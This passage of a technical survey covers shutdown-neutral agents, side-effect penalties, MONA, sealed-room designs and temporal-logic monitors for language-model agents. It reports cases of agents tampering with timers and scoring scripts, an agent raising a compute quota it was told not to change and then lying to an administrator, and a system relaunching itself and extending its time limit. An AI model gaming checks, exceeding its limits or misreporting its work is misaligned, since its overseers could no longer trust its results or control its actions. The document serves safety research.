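Thornley had already considered a similar objection. He argued that the tax evader makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no such preference about how long it runs, so its reasoning is consistent with what it wants. This defends the agent's rationality, but its user may well care how long it runs.

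Thornley accepts that neutrality has a drawback. In one example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work leaves a 99 percent chance that the agent will continue and earn another $100, while theft leaves only a 1 percent chance. The expected totals are $100 and $3, but stealing brings in $1 more whether shutdown is early or late, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. That is a reasonable answer for mistakes people can undo, but not for a first mistake that does serious damage.

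The loss is smaller if the agent's choices do not affect when it stops. Thornley derives a stronger condition under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent still invests. If it can earn $1 now or $3 at the next step, the totals over the two possible lengths are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits for the $3. When an operator decides how long the agent runs, an agent that does not try to extend its run is doing what the designer wanted. The loss is serious when staying in operation is part of the job, or when the threat of shutdown would otherwise deter the agent from recklessness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score does not measure total coins and leave that test to future work, so the size of the loss is still unknown.

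### How far the gridworld results carry

The failures in these experiments are more likely than the remedies to carry over to larger systems. The photo finish and the deliberate crash result from how rewards are summed into the return, so a more capable agent with the same objective would have the same incentive and may find subtler ways to act on it. A remedy, however, has to work in situations the agent never met in training. The evidence for DReST comes from small grids and from language models answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, not from agents that could prevent shutdown.

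DReST also depends on an accurate record of how long each run lasted. Thornley argues that POST should be easy to train because the length of a run is easy to observe. In the grids, the training program counts the steps. If an agent could edit that count, it could report whichever length was rarer and collect the larger reward without changing how long it ran.

Neutrality also concerns only when shutdown happens. The reporting agent's clean plan and retry plan both end with the agent off at position 20, so they have the same length, and POST allows any preference between them. An agent that is neutral about when it shuts down can therefore still choose the retry plan, which leaves behind the program that emails the client for months.

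## Reinforcement learning experiments on effects that outlast the episode

An agent whose reward covers only the current episode gains nothing from later events, but it may still affect them. The retry program helps deliver the report on time, and the months of emails are a by-product. Training can also favour later effects themselves when it compares agents over many episodes, even if no single reward counts those effects. A penalty for side effects can address by-products, but preventing selection for later effects requires changing the training process.

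### By-products and future tasks

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives a simple example of a by-product. A robot receives its tasks one at a time, first to move block A to the red region and then to move block B to the blue region. During the first task, a planner that considers only the current task puts block F in the blue region, so the robot later needs an extra step to move it. A planner that also estimates the effort of future tasks puts F in an unused region instead, which takes slightly more effort at first.

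Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build the same idea into an agent's reward. They add a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from state s to task i's goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets the weight of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal, so the designer doesn't have to list the side effects to avoid. If 40 of 100 possible goals require an intact vase, breaking the vase sets 40 of the 100 terms to 0.

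This bonus also rewards the agent for preventing changes that people make, a problem Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Suppose a diner is about to eat some sushi, and two future tasks are equally likely, one that needs the sushi uneaten and one that needs it eaten. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, an agent that keeps the sushi from the diner earns a total bonus of about 0.99 from the next step on, because both tasks remain possible. An agent that lets the diner eat earns about 0.50.

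They solve this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which represents what would happen by default. An imaginary reference agent follows the baseline from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken. If the real agent is then n steps from a task's goal and the reference agent is n′ steps away, the task's value in a deterministic environment is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent therefore can't earn more for a task than the reference agent would. In the sushi example, the diner eats the sushi in the reference run, so the task that needs it uneaten is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no policy earns a higher total bonus than the baseline.

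The experiments tested the bonus with Q-learning in five small grids. In Sushi, the agent can take a plate off a conveyor belt before a diner gets it. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, the agent must push a box aside, and the quickest way leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the two coin grids, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table shows the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other grids) per episode. The reversibility reward is an older method that rewards only the ability to return to the starting state.

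| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

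The reversibility reward fails in Box because every route to the goal makes the starting state unreachable. The agent loses the reward whichever route it takes, so it takes the fastest. The exact future-task bonus with a baseline succeeds wherever the computer had enough memory to calculate it. When a neural network approximates the bonus, the agent causes about one side effect per episode in the hardest grid, which is better than three but still unreliable, and these grids are tiny.

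The bonus would penalise the retry program, but perhaps only slightly. If a later agent could stop the program in one step, every future task that requires a quiet inbox would take one more step and lose 1 percent of its value. The loss would be no larger if nobody ever stopped the program and the client received emails for months, because the bonus measures what a later agent *could* achieve rather than what actually happens. The penalty would be large only if the program were hard to stop.

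### Delayed effects and undoing the task

The choice of baseline matters most for delayed effects. Earlier side-effect penalties compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the previous step. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, it gets no penalty when the vase lands, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step. Researchers therefore added forward simulations, which predict at the moment of the drop that the vase will break.

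Krakovna and colleagues show that this repair is incomplete. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The forward simulation penalises the agent for opening the door, which it must do anyway. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A comparison with a run in which the agent did nothing from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close it, because the vase is intact in that run.

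This comparison can also reward the agent for undoing its own work, which is known as offsetting. Suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back to match the do-nothing run, in which the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the vase being safe rather than for rescuing it. The deadline rule F≤10 *done* has the same weakness as the rescue reward, because *done* only has to be true at the step when the report arrives. An agent with a from-the-start baseline could deliver the report and then delete the client's copy.

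Chance events complicate the comparison further. If a visitor breaks a vase in 10 percent of runs, the agent should leave the visitor alone in those runs and keep the vase intact in the others. The reference run must therefore contain the same chance events as the real one. A simulator can repeat these events by reusing its random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to repeat them outside a simulation.

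### How selection across episodes rewards later effects

Side-effect penalties assume that training doesn't favour later effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether that is true of learners that maximise only their immediate reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by making its readers more predictable, as well as by predicting their clicks better.

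Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. The learner's discount factor is 0, so each step is in effect its own episode.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current step's reward should defect, and one that cooperates is giving up current reward to get more in a later episode.

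Simple learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly makes small changes to the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, and shorter intervals made this more likely.

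No learner's own update counted later rewards, but the outer loop could still favour cooperation. Suppose it ranks learners by their reward at the last of ten steps. A steady defector earns −0.5 at that step because it defected at the step before, while a steady cooperator earns 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. When they used an ordinary policy gradient algorithm as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only when outer-loop updates were more than one step apart.

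Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because the agent usually repeats its previous action, its estimate of the value of defecting comes largely from steps that follow another defection, when rewards are low. But the agent settled into cooperation only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the favourable state. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

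They also built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Below 60 percent it caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners exploit the opportunity to change their users.

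An organisation that repeatedly replaces its agents can act as an outer loop too. Suppose one version of the reporting agent delivers on time in 95 percent of episodes. Another version spends part of each episode persuading the client to ask for simpler reports. It delivers on time in 93 percent of episodes in the first month and 97 percent in the second. If the designer keeps the version with the better second month, selection favours agents that influence later episodes, even though no episode's reward counts anything after its last step.

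### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, uses N learners and N copies of the environment, and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison, so the benefit of cooperating goes to a competing learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with simple learners, except in a population of ten with comparisons after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs settled into mostly cooperating.

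In the news recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under population-based training. The copies become less alike as their users change, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. Swapping also requires that the copies do not influence each other. This would not hold if versions of the reporting agent all wrote to the same client, because each version would still encounter the effects of its own earlier messages after a swap.

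### Making every step its own episode

Another approach shortens the period over which the agent's own learning counts rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training splits each run into single steps and chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove, using a diagram of causes and effects, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones.

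They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two used a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and had two steps each.

In the first experiment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

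In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. The correct answer in the data always matches nationality, but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which did not trigger a monitor for mentions of nationality. Its performance fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

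The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole, which earns twice the reward. This is also horizon gaming, since the agent gains by preventing the episode from ending. The MONA agent pushes in one box and stops. When Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behaviour, so MONA can work even when the agent has already learned the trick.

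### What MONA costs and what it misses

In the tests and loan experiments, the measured reward lost under MONA came from strategies nobody wanted. A more serious drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. None of their three environments has an obvious equivalent, so the experiments provide little evidence about the size of this drawback. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems' mistakes were still limited and detectable.

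The quality of the approval also matters. In Camera Dropbox, noisy approval made the agent fail more often unless it had a longer horizon, and lengthening the horizon eventually brought the camera trick back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the text, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer therefore has to base approval on its own judgement of the plan, not on the plan's outcome.

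*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. For the original experiment, Heath used the released results instead of new full-length training runs. In those results, the ordinary agent used the camera trick in 91.5 percent of cases, while the MONA agent never used it and did the intended task in 99.9 percent. In new experiments, Heath trained simple classifiers to predict intended and unintended behaviour and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained with this approval never used the trick, but did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of cases.

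These were small pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that rarely manages to do anything has little chance to cheat. The result shows that learned approval can be too weak to train a useful agent quickly, but not whether it stays safe once the agent becomes competent.

MONA also doesn't prevent harmful by-products of a single action, because it removes only the incentive to prepare for later rewards. The reporting agent can start the retry program in one step, which immediately improves the chance of delivery. Unless the overseer foresees the months of emails that will follow, they will approve the action for making delivery more reliable, and MONA will train the agent to take it.

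### Ending the episode when the door opens

A more radical proposal makes it physically impossible for the agent to affect the outside world before its reward is final. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter first set out a version of this proposal in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and developed it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The agent runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

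The agent maximises only the current episode's reward. It can gain power outside only through the door, and by the time it does, all the rewards it could increase are fixed. This removes the agent's reason to seek later effects, which a rule forbidding them would not do.

The argument depends on the physical assumption that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that might meet it: a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a metal cage that blocks radio signals and near-vacuums between the layers. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. They also have to assume that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes, and can't control the emission of particles that pass through glass.

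Even with a perfect room, someone can later change the agent's rewards, because they are stored in computer memory. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer finally stores, which fits all its experience as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. It would then have a reason to persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that alters the number.

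Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that tracks outside events while the door is closed should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen. They prove that if this is true and the preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably settle on harmless models eventually. As preliminary evidence, they compared agents for ten standard control problems and found that problems with more state variables tended to need larger neural networks. The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to settle, and the agent requires far too much computation to build.

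Lasting effects can occur as by-products here too. The operator leaves the room with whatever the agent wrote, and a convincing but wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. If the operator acts on the wrong answer for years, the agent has caused a lasting effect that it had no incentive to cause or prevent.

### What temporal logic can express

A formula over one trace can express part of each remedy. For the sealed room, G(*open* → G ¬*reward*) means that the agent receives no positive reward once the door has opened in that episode. For MONA, ¬*outcome* U *approved* requires the overseer to approve an action before its outcome is known. For context swapping, a formula can require every learner to change environments after each step.

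The properties that make these remedies work are harder to express, because they concern what would have happened otherwise.

| Remedy | Comparison it depends on |
|---|---|
| Future-task bonus with a baseline | Which tasks would be achievable if the agent had done nothing? |
| Context swapping | Would the learner have scored differently if it had acted differently before? |
| MONA | Would the approval have been the same if the outcome had been different? |
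| Sealed room | Would the outside world have been the same if the agent had written something else? |

In the failed loan experiment, the unchanging copy of the model gave its verdict before the agent made its own decision, so the approval came first, as the MONA formula requires. But the approval still depended on an outcome that the agent could influence.

The reversibility reward is an intermediate case. The CTL formula AG EF *start* requires the starting state to remain reachable, but it doesn't compare the run with one in which the agent did nothing, so it can't distinguish a necessary irreversible change from an avoidable one.

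The labelling function has to compare the agent with the baseline, as it does for the *effect* proposition. In a simulator, it can run both with the same random seed and set a proposition *worse* to true if the agent has made some future task harder than the baseline would have. The rule that *worse* must be false at position 20 is then finitary. For a deployed agent, only one of the two runs takes place, so the value of *worse* has to come from a prediction of the other.

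## Language-model agents that altered timers and time limits

In most of the experiments so far, the agent could not alter the clock. A language-model agent that writes and runs code often can, because its code runs on the same machine as the program that times it. Researchers have recorded several cases in which such agents falsified a timing or tried to raise their own time limit. Most come from tests of code speed, where agents score higher for shorter measured times.

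### Agents that falsified their running times

The largest count comes from Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, who built a benchmark at the chip maker NVIDIA. Each of its 235 problems asks for a faster version of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Lin and colleagues set several language-model agents to work on each problem. An agent submits a kernel, and a test harness runs it, compares its output with that of a reference program, and measures how long it takes. The benchmark turns the measured time into a score:

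S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

Here T_k is the kernel's measured running time, T_b is the running time of a good existing version, and T_SOL (for "speed of light") is an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. Suppose T_SOL is 50 microseconds and T_b is 100. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5. If the same kernel makes the timer record 55 microseconds, it scores 50/55, or 0.91, without running any faster.

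The harness and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, which was 14.5 percent of about 4,060.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% | the work |
| Replaced a function that measures time | 134 | 3.3% | the timer's reading |
| Ran work where the timer did not look | 100 | 2.5% | the period the timer covered |
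| Returned results saved from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% | the work |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | mixed |

Only the second and third rows clearly show clock tampering. Together they cover 234 submissions, or 5.8 percent. In the first and fourth rows, the timer was right, but the kernel had done less work than the problem required.

Both kinds of tampering produce a reading below the true time, but they need different remedies. A clock that the agent cannot edit would stop the 134 kernels that replaced timing functions. It would not stop the other 100, because their timer correctly measured one queue of work while the rest ran in another. The harness wrongly labelled these kernels *done* when the first queue was empty, although the other was still running.

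### Defences and the honest code they exclude

Lin and colleagues added a defence for each kind of exploit:

- The harness checks the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after each kernel runs, to detect any replacement.
- It bans additional streams (queues of work for the GPU), counts the program's threads, and makes the GPU finish any outstanding work.
- It gives the kernel fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run, and repeats the correctness test with random inputs.
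- A language model reads each submission before it runs, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline.

Lin and colleagues also use T_SOL to check for tampering. If a kernel appears to run faster than this estimate of the hardware's limit, they inspect both the kernel and the estimate. This catches careless tampering, such as a reading of 1 microsecond in the example above, but not a reading of 55 microseconds. A kernel that doesn't tamper with the timer can also beat the estimate, which is based only on input sizes and doesn't account for shortcuts that depend on the input values.

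The ban on additional streams has the clearest drawback. Programmers also use streams legitimately to run independent operations at the same time, so the ban may leave a legitimate kernel unable to match the baseline. Lin and colleagues accept this because the heavy calculations in language models typically gain little from multiple streams. The harness also relies on the default memory manager of PyTorch, a machine learning library. This manager may hold on to memory after a program has released it, which can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage when a problem needs more than half of the GPU's memory.

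The harness has a more flexible rule for precision. Some problems don't need full 32-bit precision, so a kernel may calculate with less if its inputs and outputs have the right types and its results stay within a tight tolerance. This works because the harness can measure the error in the output, whereas the output alone doesn't show whether a kernel used a second stream to save time or to hide work.

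The 14.5 percent figure includes only the exploits that these checks detected. Lin and colleagues note that new exploits occasionally appear, and they give no error rate for the language model that reads the code. Agents in later rounds could build on any earlier kernel that had passed the checks, so an undetected exploit could have spread to other agents.

### When training rewards a false timing

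A false timing can do more damage during training, because it changes the model. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 similar tasks. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream, and the model learned to create other streams and run work on them untimed. Suppose the reference program and the new program both need 10 milliseconds, but the new one moves 9 milliseconds of work to a second stream. The timer records 1 millisecond, so the reward is 10 when it should be about 1. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8 percent) exploited the timer in this way. This produced a reported 18-fold overall speedup, which they describe as entirely artificial.

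The training method could reinforce the exploit in two ways. The reward made the model more likely to write similar programs. Each training prompt also contained two earlier programs with their scores. High-scoring programs were more likely to be selected, so a program with a false timing could become an example for the model to learn from and improve on.

Li and colleagues say that changing the prompt was not enough to fix this. They changed the timer so that it waits for all the program's streams before it stops. In the example, it would now record 9 milliseconds if the two parts ran at the same time, and 10 if they ran one after the other. Unlike a ban, this change lets legitimate parallel programs record their shorter times, but it works only for streams that the harness knows about.

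The trained model's programs were 3.12 times faster than the reference on average, with a median of 1.42. Li and colleagues took other precautions too, so the drop from 18 can't be attributed to the new timer alone. A second model examined any program whose reward suddenly jumped, using a database of known exploits. The team also limited large rewards by measuring each reward in standard deviations from the mean and capping it at 1.5. If the mean speedup is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, every speedup above 3 earns the same reward.

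This limit makes a false 18-fold speedup worth no more than a real 3-fold speedup, but it also limits the reward for large speedups that are real. One of the model's programs ran 64 times faster than the reference because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation that gives the same result. Someone still has to read the code to tell such a program from one that tampered with the timing, because the limit applies to both.

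More careful measurement would not have solved the problem either. Li and colleagues' procedure times each program for 30 minutes, runs it and the reference in random order, and repeats any speedup above 3 on a second GPU. This reduces random error, but a second GPU with the same faulty timer gives the same false reading. GitHub users found another exploit, in which the program delayed its calculation until the timer had stopped.

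### How often agents tamper

Outside evaluators have also found tampering. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) summarises tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR detected o3 trying to exploit the scoring in roughly 1 percent of all task attempts. In a task to speed up a GPU kernel, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to alter the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a very short time.

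Five out of 24 is 21 percent, but with so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 9 to 40 percent. Even so, the contrast with the overall figure of 1 percent shows that an average over many tasks can be low despite a high rate in the few where the agent can access the timer and benefits from a low reading.

The counts from the three studies are not directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues counted submissions, Li and colleagues counted one program per task, and METR counted runs. A designer who treats a per-submission rate as the risk per run could badly underestimate that risk. For example, if an agent submits 20 kernels in a run and each has an independent 5.8 percent chance of tampering with the clock, the chance that at least one does so is about 70 percent.

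How often models exploit their scoring also changes with training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, none involving a timer, where an unintended action earns a high score. In one, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty, and some models invented a summary because the scoring program checked only the format. The study included four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

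These are relative increases, so a rise of 100 percent could be from 5 to 10 percent of attempts. They still make it unsafe to apply a rate measured on o3 in 2025 to a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It is not established how often the models of late 2026 alter time limits or leave programs running after a task.

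Collections of striking cases can't establish how often such behaviour occurs, because they leave out the unremarkable runs needed to calculate a rate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gathers 26 anecdotes of AI systems that surprised their developers. Most are first-hand and new, which makes them useful evidence that such behaviour is possible.

### What the agent knew about the limit

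An older case involved The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that ran machine learning experiments and wrote papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiments faster.

A critic who studied the released code doubted that the system had broken any rule. Its job was to edit an experiment file, and the limit it tried to change seems to have been in an early version of that file. In the released version, a separate program enforces the limit, and the prompts don't mention the limit or forbid changing it. On this reading, the system acted like a junior programmer who makes a failing test pass by giving it more time. The early version is not public, so it remains unclear whether the system broke a rule.

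In another run, the same system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. The critic may well be right to blame an ambiguous instruction about who should start the next experiment, but the processes had to be stopped whatever their cause, as did the reporting agent's retry program.

In a later test, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to OpenAI's summary, one agent was given 100 credits of computing power for an urgent training job that needed more, and was explicitly told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When an administrator later asked about the unusual computing use, the agent falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit.

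This limit was on computing power, not time, but a model could edit a deadline stored in a similar file in the same way. The false answer is better evidence of deliberate evasion than the edit, because a misunderstanding about permission would not explain why the model answered falsely. However, Apollo's tests give the model a goal and strongly push it to pursue it, so the case shows what the model can do under pressure, not how it usually behaves.

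Clear instructions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In the tests that Thorstad reviews, some models avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, and clearer instructions prevented much of this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Giving the model a way to report that it couldn't complete the task had a similar effect.

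A false timing alone is weak evidence of intent, because search processes with no understanding of a clock can produce similar results. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, without capacitors, the parts that normally set the rhythm. Evolution kept whatever scored well, and it produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but the circuit was a radio receiver. It amplified signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough to pass during each 2-millisecond measurement.

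How a designer can prevent tampering depends on its cause. If the agent misunderstood its permissions, a better prompt may be enough. If training rewarded false timings, the timer and the reward need to change, and the model may need retraining. If the agent knowingly evades limits, its reports about time are also unreliable.

### Putting the limit outside the agent's reach

Other automated research systems handle time limits more carefully. In *CodeScientist* (2025), each experiment runs in a container that stops it after a set time, such as 7,200 seconds. The agent's prompt includes this limit and notes that files saved before the cut-off will survive. It also instructs the agent to use less data if an experiment is too slow, and to report having done so, but not to change what the experiment does. The agent therefore has a legitimate way to respond to the limit, which the AI Scientist's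 prompts did not offer.

A fixed limit can be wasteful if some experiments need longer. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets its coding agent adjust the time limit on its own code, but only up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the agent normally allows 30 minutes and the maximum is two hours. It can allow 90 minutes for a slow statistical model without breaking any rule, but if it sets the limit to five hours, the code still stops after two. The formula that matters for safety then concerns the maximum, which the agent must not be able to edit.

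*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of moving the scoring script out of the agent's reach. The agents, which used either TinyLlama or a version of Qwen, tried to improve machine learning models in a folder that also contained the script. They were not told to cheat. In one condition, the agent could edit the script, and its edits affected the reported score. In another, the score came from a clean copy outside the folder. Each condition had 240 episodes per language model.

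The agents tried to change the scoring in half of the episodes. All of these attempts succeeded when the script in the folder determined the score, and none succeeded when the outside copy did. The median episode took about 25 to 31 percent longer with outside scoring. The most protected condition added only about 2 percent for a control agent that made no edits, so most of the extra time came from the agents' behaviour rather than the protection.

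The attempt rate is less general than it looks. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever the reason. The rate was one half for both language models, and each model's episodes were split equally between two agent designs, so the rate could reflect one design nearly always editing the script and the other almost never doing so. The result for outside scoring is more convincing because it does not depend on how often agents try.

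When Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, outside scoring stopped every attempt to change the score but none of the attacks that read the test data during training. Each protection blocked only one kind of attack, so the agents' designers needed both outside scoring and a separate protection for the test data. An outside clock likewise protects the time reading, but the agent can still hide unfinished work or report that it has finished early. The harness therefore has to check both the time and the claim that the work is done. A formal monitor needs the same two checks if its events come from the agent's machine.

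When an agent can't alter the clock, the absence of tampering doesn't show that the agent is unwilling to tamper. A log of failed attempts, like the one Atinafu and Cohen kept, partly distinguishes unwilling agents from those that are only unable, because an agent that tries to edit a protected file leaves a record. The log can't identify an agent that would tamper but doesn't try because it has worked out that the attempt would fail or that someone is watching.

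Even simple programs can behave differently when they are being tested. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with self-copying computer programs in which researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it, then copy themselves faster once it was over.

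## Temporal-logic monitors for language-model agents

A runtime monitor is a program outside the agent that checks each action against a specification, much as a shield does for a trained controller. For a language-model agent, the monitor usually checks tool calls, the structured requests through which the model reads a file, sends an email or runs a script. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can stop a call before it takes effect.

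### From a tool call to a verdict

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a typical design, called ContrAgent. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to an event log. A labelling function turns the call, its arguments and some running counts into true or false propositions. The monitor then works out what still has to hold for the formula to be true, and gives one of four verdicts: permanently true, permanently false, true if the log ended here, or false if it ended here.

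The monitor intervenes only when a formula is permanently false. It can then block the call, replace it with a safe alternative or ask a person. It also returns a short explanation so that the model can try something else.

Suppose the reporting agent may start its retry program but must stop it within three further actions. The rule is G(*start* → F≤3 *stop*).

| Position | Time | Proposed action | What must still hold | Verdict |
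|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9:00 | read a file | nothing | true if the log ended here |
| 1 | 9:01 | start the retry program | F≤2 *stop* from position 2 | false if the log ended here |
| 2 | 9:02 | save a draft | F≤1 *stop* from position 3 | false if the log ended here |
| 3 | 9:03 | run a script | F≤0 *stop* at position 4 | false if the log ended here |
| 4 | 9:50 | send an email | impossible | permanently false, so blocked |
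| 4 | 9:51 | stop the retry program | nothing | true if the log ended here |

The monitor removes the blocked email from the log, so the next proposal takes position 4 again. The agent obeys the rule, but the retry program runs for 50 minutes because the script at position 3 is slow.

### Rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that intervenes while the model is still generating a tool call. Its rules use five predicates. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* a later one, and *Seq* two calls in order. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one. Rules can also refer to arguments, earlier outputs and data held by the tools. For example, an agent in an online shop may look up an order only after it has found the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the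 order.

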